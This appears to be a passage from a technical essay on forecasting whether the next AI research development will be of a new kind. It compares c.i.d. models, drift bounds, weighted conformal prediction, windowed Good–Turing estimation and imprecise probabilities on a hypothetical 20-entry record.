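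The main advantage of c.i.d. models is that they can give more weight to recent entries. In an example from Berti and colleagues, the novelty probability after n observations is qⁿ, where q is a number between 0 and 1. The latest entry adds 1 − q to the probability that its kind comes next, the one before adds (1 − q)q, and so on. With q = 0.9, the expected number of kinds in 20 entries is 8.8, close to the 8 in the running record, and the novelty probability is 0.12. A kind seen only in the last entry has a 0.10 chance of coming next, compared with 0.014 for a kind seen only in the first. An exchangeable rule would give both kinds the same chance.

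This model suits a field where researchers gradually lose interest in old lines of work. But the novelty probability of 0.12 depends only on the length of the record, as in the Ewens rule with a fixed θ. The model also implies that, on average, only about 10 kinds will ever appear.

Berti and colleagues also describe a model in which the observations are exchangeable until some event in the record, such as the appearance of the eighth kind, after which the forecaster switches to recency weighting. If the running record followed the two-parameter rule up to entry 20 and the forecaster then switched, with q = 0.9, the novelty probability would fall from 0.238 to 0.214 after one more entry and to 0.193 after two, whatever those entries were. The model includes a change point and is still c.i.d., but it can't represent a change that the forecaster expects to bring more novelty.

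Berti, Dreassi and colleagues note in *A Predictive Approach to Bayesian Nonparametrics* that if we drop a large number of early observations from a c.i.d. sequence, the probabilities for the rest approach those of an exchangeable sequence. They prove that recurring kinds eventually account for all the probability if and only if the chance of a new kind tends to zero, as in Kingman's paintbox with p₀ = 0. Fortini and Petrone use rules of this type as quick approximations to exchangeable models. These rules are less useful to someone who doubts that AI research will ever stabilize. Bassetti and colleagues point out that no counterpart of de Finetti's theorem was available for c.i.d. sequences, so a forecaster can't interpret them as mixtures of simpler processes.

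### Limits on how far the process has moved

Another approach lets the process change, but only by a limited amount. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It runs from 0 to 1, rather than from 0 to 2 as it did earlier for finite exchangeable sequences.

Suppose the entries in the record came from one distribution, and the next development comes from another at most d away. The probability of any event then differs between the two distributions by at most d, including the probability that the next development is of a kind not in the record. If the true novelty probability was 0.20 under the old distribution and d is 0.15, it is between 0.05 and 0.35 under the new one.

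The extremes occur only if the whole shift is between known and unseen kinds. If translation lost 15 percentage points to chip design and both were already in the record, the distance would be 0.15 but the novelty probability would not change. A forecaster could get a narrower range by limiting only the change in the total share of unseen kinds, but would then be assuming most of the answer.

The forecaster doesn't know the true value of 0.20 either. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025) prove in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* that, for n independent draws from a fixed distribution, the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most 5/(n − 2), whatever the share of each kind. With 20 entries, this allows a typical error of 0.53, which is almost no guarantee. They also quote a sharper bound of 1/n from the statistician Herbert Robbins, which reduces the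 typical error to at most 0.22. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error then has at least an 80% chance of being less than 0.5.

Much of this width comes from covering the worst possible distribution. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derive an approximation for long records that uses the record's own counts:

$$\text{mean squared error} \approx \frac{g(1-g) + v}{n}$$

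Here g is the Good–Turing estimate, and v is the proportion of entries whose kind appears exactly twice. For the running record, g is 0.20 and v is 0, so the typical error is about 0.09, close to the 0.10 from Good's approximation.

| Allowance for sampling error | Range with no drift | Range with d = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| None, true value assumed to be 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| Two typical errors, long-record approximation | 0.02 to 0.38 | 0 to 0.53 |
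| At least 80% guarantee, from Robbins's bound | 0 to 0.70 | 0 to 0.85 |

The middle row is the most reasonable working range, although 20 entries are few for such an approximation. Guarantees with higher confidence are useless here. Rajaraman and colleagues quote a bound from David McAllester and Robert Schapire that, at 95% confidence, allows an error of up to 9.8 in a quantity that can't exceed 1. The record would need nearly 5,800 entries to bring this bound below 1.

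A longer record reduces the sampling error but not d. It may even increase d, because the oldest entries probably came from a process less like today's. Dropping those entries increases the sampling error again.

The forecaster also has to supply d, because the record covers only the past. It is also a poor guide to past drift. Even if the running record is divided as evenly as possible into two halves of ten entries, the proportions of each kind in the two halves differ by a total variation distance of 0.30, because each singleton can only be in one half and the kinds with three entries can't be split equally. That distance is twice the assumed d, and it can arise without any change in the process. A value such as 0.15 must therefore come from outside the record, for example from knowledge of how quickly laboratories are moving researchers between fields.

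### Conformal prediction and recent entries

*Conformal prediction* uses ranks, as the conformal tests of exchangeability do, to build a set that should contain the next observation with a chosen probability, called the target coverage. The set reaches this target if the observations are exchangeable. A related result limits how far coverage can fall below the target when drift is gradual.

In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2023) allow the past entries to have different weights w₁, …, wₙ between 0 and 1. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives their guarantee in full. If the target is c, then

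$$P(\text{next observation is in the set}) \ge c - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_i d_i, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + w_1 + \cdots + w_n}$$

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence, including the next observation, and the same sequence with entry i and the next observation swapped. If the sequence is exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0 and the guarantee is the usual one.

When the process drifts, older entries tend to have larger values of dᵢ, so they should get smaller weights. Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor with each step into the past. Suppose there are 20 independent entries and the distribution moves by 0.01 from each entry to the next. For an entry k places before the next observation, dᵢ is then at most 0.02k, because a swap changes two places in the sequence. If the target coverage is 80%, equal weights guarantee only 60%.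 Weights of 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, starting from the latest entry, raise the guarantee to 67%.

Discounting the past faster can make the forecast uninformative. With a factor of 0.7, the past entries together have only 70% of the total weight, and the next observation has the rest. The method can then reach 80% coverage only by including every possible outcome in the set.

The forecaster has to choose the weights before seeing the data. *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022) describes them as fixed, and recommends large weights for points whose distribution is similar to the next point's. A forecaster who starts to favour recent entries after noticing the late singletons loses the guarantee. The forecaster also has to supply the values of dᵢ, as with simple bounded drift.

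The same swapping argument applies to novelty. Before the record begins, the chance that the next observation will be the only one of its kind among all n + 1 differs by at most dᵢ from the chance that entry i will be. We can therefore replace the Good–Turing estimate with the singletons' share of the total weight, with an allowance for drift equal to the weighted average of the dᵢ. With a factor of 0.9, the estimate for the running record depends strongly on the order of its entries.

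| Places of the four singletons | Good–Turing | Weighted by recency |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 16, 17, 19, 20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

This calculation uses the order of the entries, which exchangeable rules ignore, and does not require a model of change points. But it relies mainly on the last few entries, so its sampling error is larger. The latest kinds also tend to be singletons, which raises a recency-weighted estimate.

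### Dependence with a stable long-run distribution

Observations can depend strongly on their neighbours even if the process has not changed. A laboratory that publishes a new method often publishes two or three follow-ups straight afterwards. If this pattern stays the same and each kind keeps a fixed long-run share, the forecaster can try to estimate the *missing mass*, the total long-run share of the kinds absent from the record.

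The Good–Turing estimate can be badly wrong here. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) illustrate this in *Just Wing It* with a "sticky" Markov chain, which usually repeats its last observation. Suppose each development has a 90% chance of repeating the previous kind and a 10% chance of being a fresh pick from a huge number of equally likely kinds. Twenty entries will contain about three kinds, nearly all of them in long runs. An entry in the middle of the record is a singleton only if it and the next entry are both fresh picks, which has a 1% chance of happening. Even counting the two ends, where singletons are more likely, the Good–Turing estimate averages only about 0.02.

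The missing mass is nearly 1, because the record covers only three of a huge number of kinds. The chance that the next development is of a new kind is 0.10. Under independent sampling these two quantities would be equal, but here they differ by a factor of about ten.

Pananjady and colleagues correct the estimate of the missing mass with a method called *windowed Good–Turing*. For each entry, the forecaster ignores all entries less than τ places away and checks whether the same kind appears anywhere else. The estimate is the proportion of entries for which it doesn't. With τ = 1, the forecaster ignores only the entry being checked, so the result is the ordinary Good–Turing estimate.

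For example, suppose the two kinds with three entries in the running record each appear in an unbroken run, while the two largest kinds are spread out. With τ = 3, each run looks like a single episode that never recurred, so its three entries count as well. Adding these six entries to the four singletons raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.50.

The window must be long enough that entries outside it are nearly independent of the one in the middle. The length needed depends on the *mixing time* τ, the number of steps after which knowing the starting point changes the probability of any event by at most 1/4. With a suitable window, the mean squared error is at most a constant times τ/n. Pananjady and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case.

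Their theorem doesn't give a value for the constant, so it provides no numerical guarantee for a record of 20 entries. Its conditions are also hard to meet. In the sticky example the mixing time is between 5 and 20 steps, so the record holds about as much information as one to four independent observations. The forecaster also has to choose τ in advance, although the mixing time is rarely known. Pananjady and colleagues suggest a way to choose the window from the data, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

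Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2025), in *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency*, extend the method beyond Markov chains. They assume a single long-run distribution, dependence that fades exponentially as the gap between observations grows, and a finite number of kinds, which may be much larger than the number of observations. In one of their examples, independent draws sometimes appear several times in a row, much as a single AI system can produce several entries in a record.

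The method estimates the total share of the kinds seen zero times, once, twice and so on, using windowed Good–Turing for rare kinds and ordinary proportions for common ones. Its error falls roughly as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of observations, so halving the error takes 64 times as many observations. The result shows that the problem can be solved in principle, but it gives no usable number for a record of 20 AI developments.

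Few forecasters of AI will also want the quantity being estimated, which is the chance that a fresh draw from the long-run distribution would be new. That chance applies to a development far enough in the future to be nearly independent of the latest entries, provided the distribution is still the same by then. It would not be the same if methods changed permanently, new fields took a growing share, or researchers abandoned some kinds for good.

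### Imprecise probabilities

A forecaster can give a range of probabilities, rather than a single one, to reflect how little they know. In 1996 the statistician Peter Walley proposed such a model for drawing marbles of unknown colours from a bag. Schipper cites it for the principle that, when some outcomes are still unknown, the analysis shouldn't depend on how the forecaster lists the possibilities.

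Walley's model uses a whole set of priors instead of one. Each prior counts as s extra observations, and the set contains every way of distributing them among the kinds. After n observations, the probability of an outcome seen m times ranges from m/(n + s) to (m + s)/(n + s). A new kind has m = 0, so its range is

**0 to s/(n + s)**

Walley recommended values of s between 1 and 2. For the running record, s = 1 gives a range of 0 to 0.048, and s = 2 gives 0 to 0.091. The upper limits are the Ewens estimates with θ equal to s, and for s = 1 that is De Morgan's rule. Both ranges lie well below the Good–Turing estimate of 0.20. Like De Morgan's rule, the model has the weakness of ignoring the number of kinds and the number of singletons. A range can be as misleading as a single number if the set of priors is too small.

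Schipper also suggests, but leaves to future work, an "ambiguous" version of Kingman's theorem, similar to the one Larry Epstein and Kyoungwon Seo proved for de Finetti's theorem in 2010. Such a theorem might represent a forecaster's beliefs by a set of paintbox mixtures. A simple set would use the two-parameter rule with every α from 0 to 0.7 and every θ from 0.5 to 5. The novelty probability for the running record would then range from 0.02 to 0.42.

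Both proposals still assume exchangeability. Every prior in Walley's set and every version of the two-parameter rule treats the order of the entries as uninformative. The resulting ranges cover uncertainty about the long-run shares, but not the possibility that the process will change. The forecaster could allow for such a change by combining a set of priors with a limit on drift. For example, a drift of up to 0.15 would widen the last range to between 0 and 0.57.

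A wide range for the novelty probability can still settle a decision, depending on how much money is at stake. Suppose a government agency wants to minimise its expected cost and can pay $1 million to keep a team ready to assess unfamiliar AI developments. If the team would save $10 million when the next development is of a new kind, it is worth keeping when the novelty probability is above 0.10, and the range of 0.05 to 0.35 doesn't settle whether to keep it. If the team would save $50 million, the threshold is 0.02, and the team is worth keeping across the whole range. If it would save only $2 million, the threshold is 0.50, and the team isn't worth keeping anywhere in the range.

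The objection therefore applies only when the threshold falls inside the range. The agency then needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst case, which here means keeping the team. Any disagreement with that rule would be about how much caution is appropriate. A single figure of 0.20 would also settle the decision, but only by hiding the uncertainty. A range of 0 to 1 settles a decision only if one option is better whatever happens.

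### How fully a past stretch was sampled

The Good–Turing estimate still has one use even if exchangeability ended with the latest entry. It estimates how much of the probability, under the process that produced the sample, belongs to kinds that haven't appeared in it. Chatterjee and colleagues stress that it is not built to measure future performance. If the 20 entries of the running record came from one stable process, kinds already on the record accounted for about 80% of that process's output, even if the process changed before entry 21.

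The same reasoning applies to part of a record. In the late-singleton ordering, the first 15 entries contain no singletons, so their Good–Turing coverage estimate is 100%. Fifteen entries are too few to justify that figure, but it suggests that the early process had few new kinds left to produce. The four new kinds that followed therefore more likely came from a change in the process than from the early process continuing unchanged.

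More detailed claims about the stretch need more data. The same method estimates the total probability of all the kinds seen exactly r times as (r + 1)/n times the number of kinds seen r + 1 times. No kind in the running record appears exactly twice, so the method gives the four singletons a combined probability of zero, yet it assigns a probability of 0.30 to the empty group of kinds seen exactly twice.

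Projecting far ahead is unreliable even if the process never changes. Good and Toulmin's estimator predicts how many new kinds will appear in the next m observations:

$$\Phi_1 t - \Phi_2 t^2 + \Phi_3 t^3 - \Phi_4 t^4 + \cdots, \qquad t = m/n$$

where Φᵣ is the number of kinds seen exactly r times. For the running record, it predicts 4 new kinds in the next 20 observations and −56 in the next 40. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that small changes in the counts have a large effect once m is comparable to n or larger, so such projections need a prior or some other structure.

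### The assumptions compared

The figures in the table are for the running record, and the ranges leave out sampling error unless stated otherwise.

| Assumption | What it yields | What would refute it | Whether AI developments plausibly meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | Nothing | Always |
| A past stretch was exchangeable | Known kinds made up about 80% of that process's output | A pattern in the order of entries within the stretch | Sometimes, for a short stretch or a single batch of results |
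| The next entry is exchangeable with the record | 0.20, or 0.02 to 0.38 with two typical errors | The same, or a known change since the last entry | Rarely, while models and budgets change quickly |
| C.i.d. | An estimate that depends on the chosen weights, and expected novelty that never rises | A sustained rise in the share of entries that are new | Only if the forecaster expects no trend in any kind |
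| Drift of at most d = 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.35 if the old value was 0.20 | A shift in the mix of kinds too large for d, visible only in a much longer record | Perhaps for the next few developments |
| Fading dependence and a stable long-run distribution | The chance that a draw from the long-run distribution is new, often not the chance for the next entry | Lasting trends, or kinds that researchers abandon for good | Unlikely for the field as a whole |
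| A set of exchangeable priors | 0 to 0.09 with Walley's s = 2, or 0.02 to 0.42 with a range of α and θ | The same evidence as for exchangeability | No more often than exchangeability |
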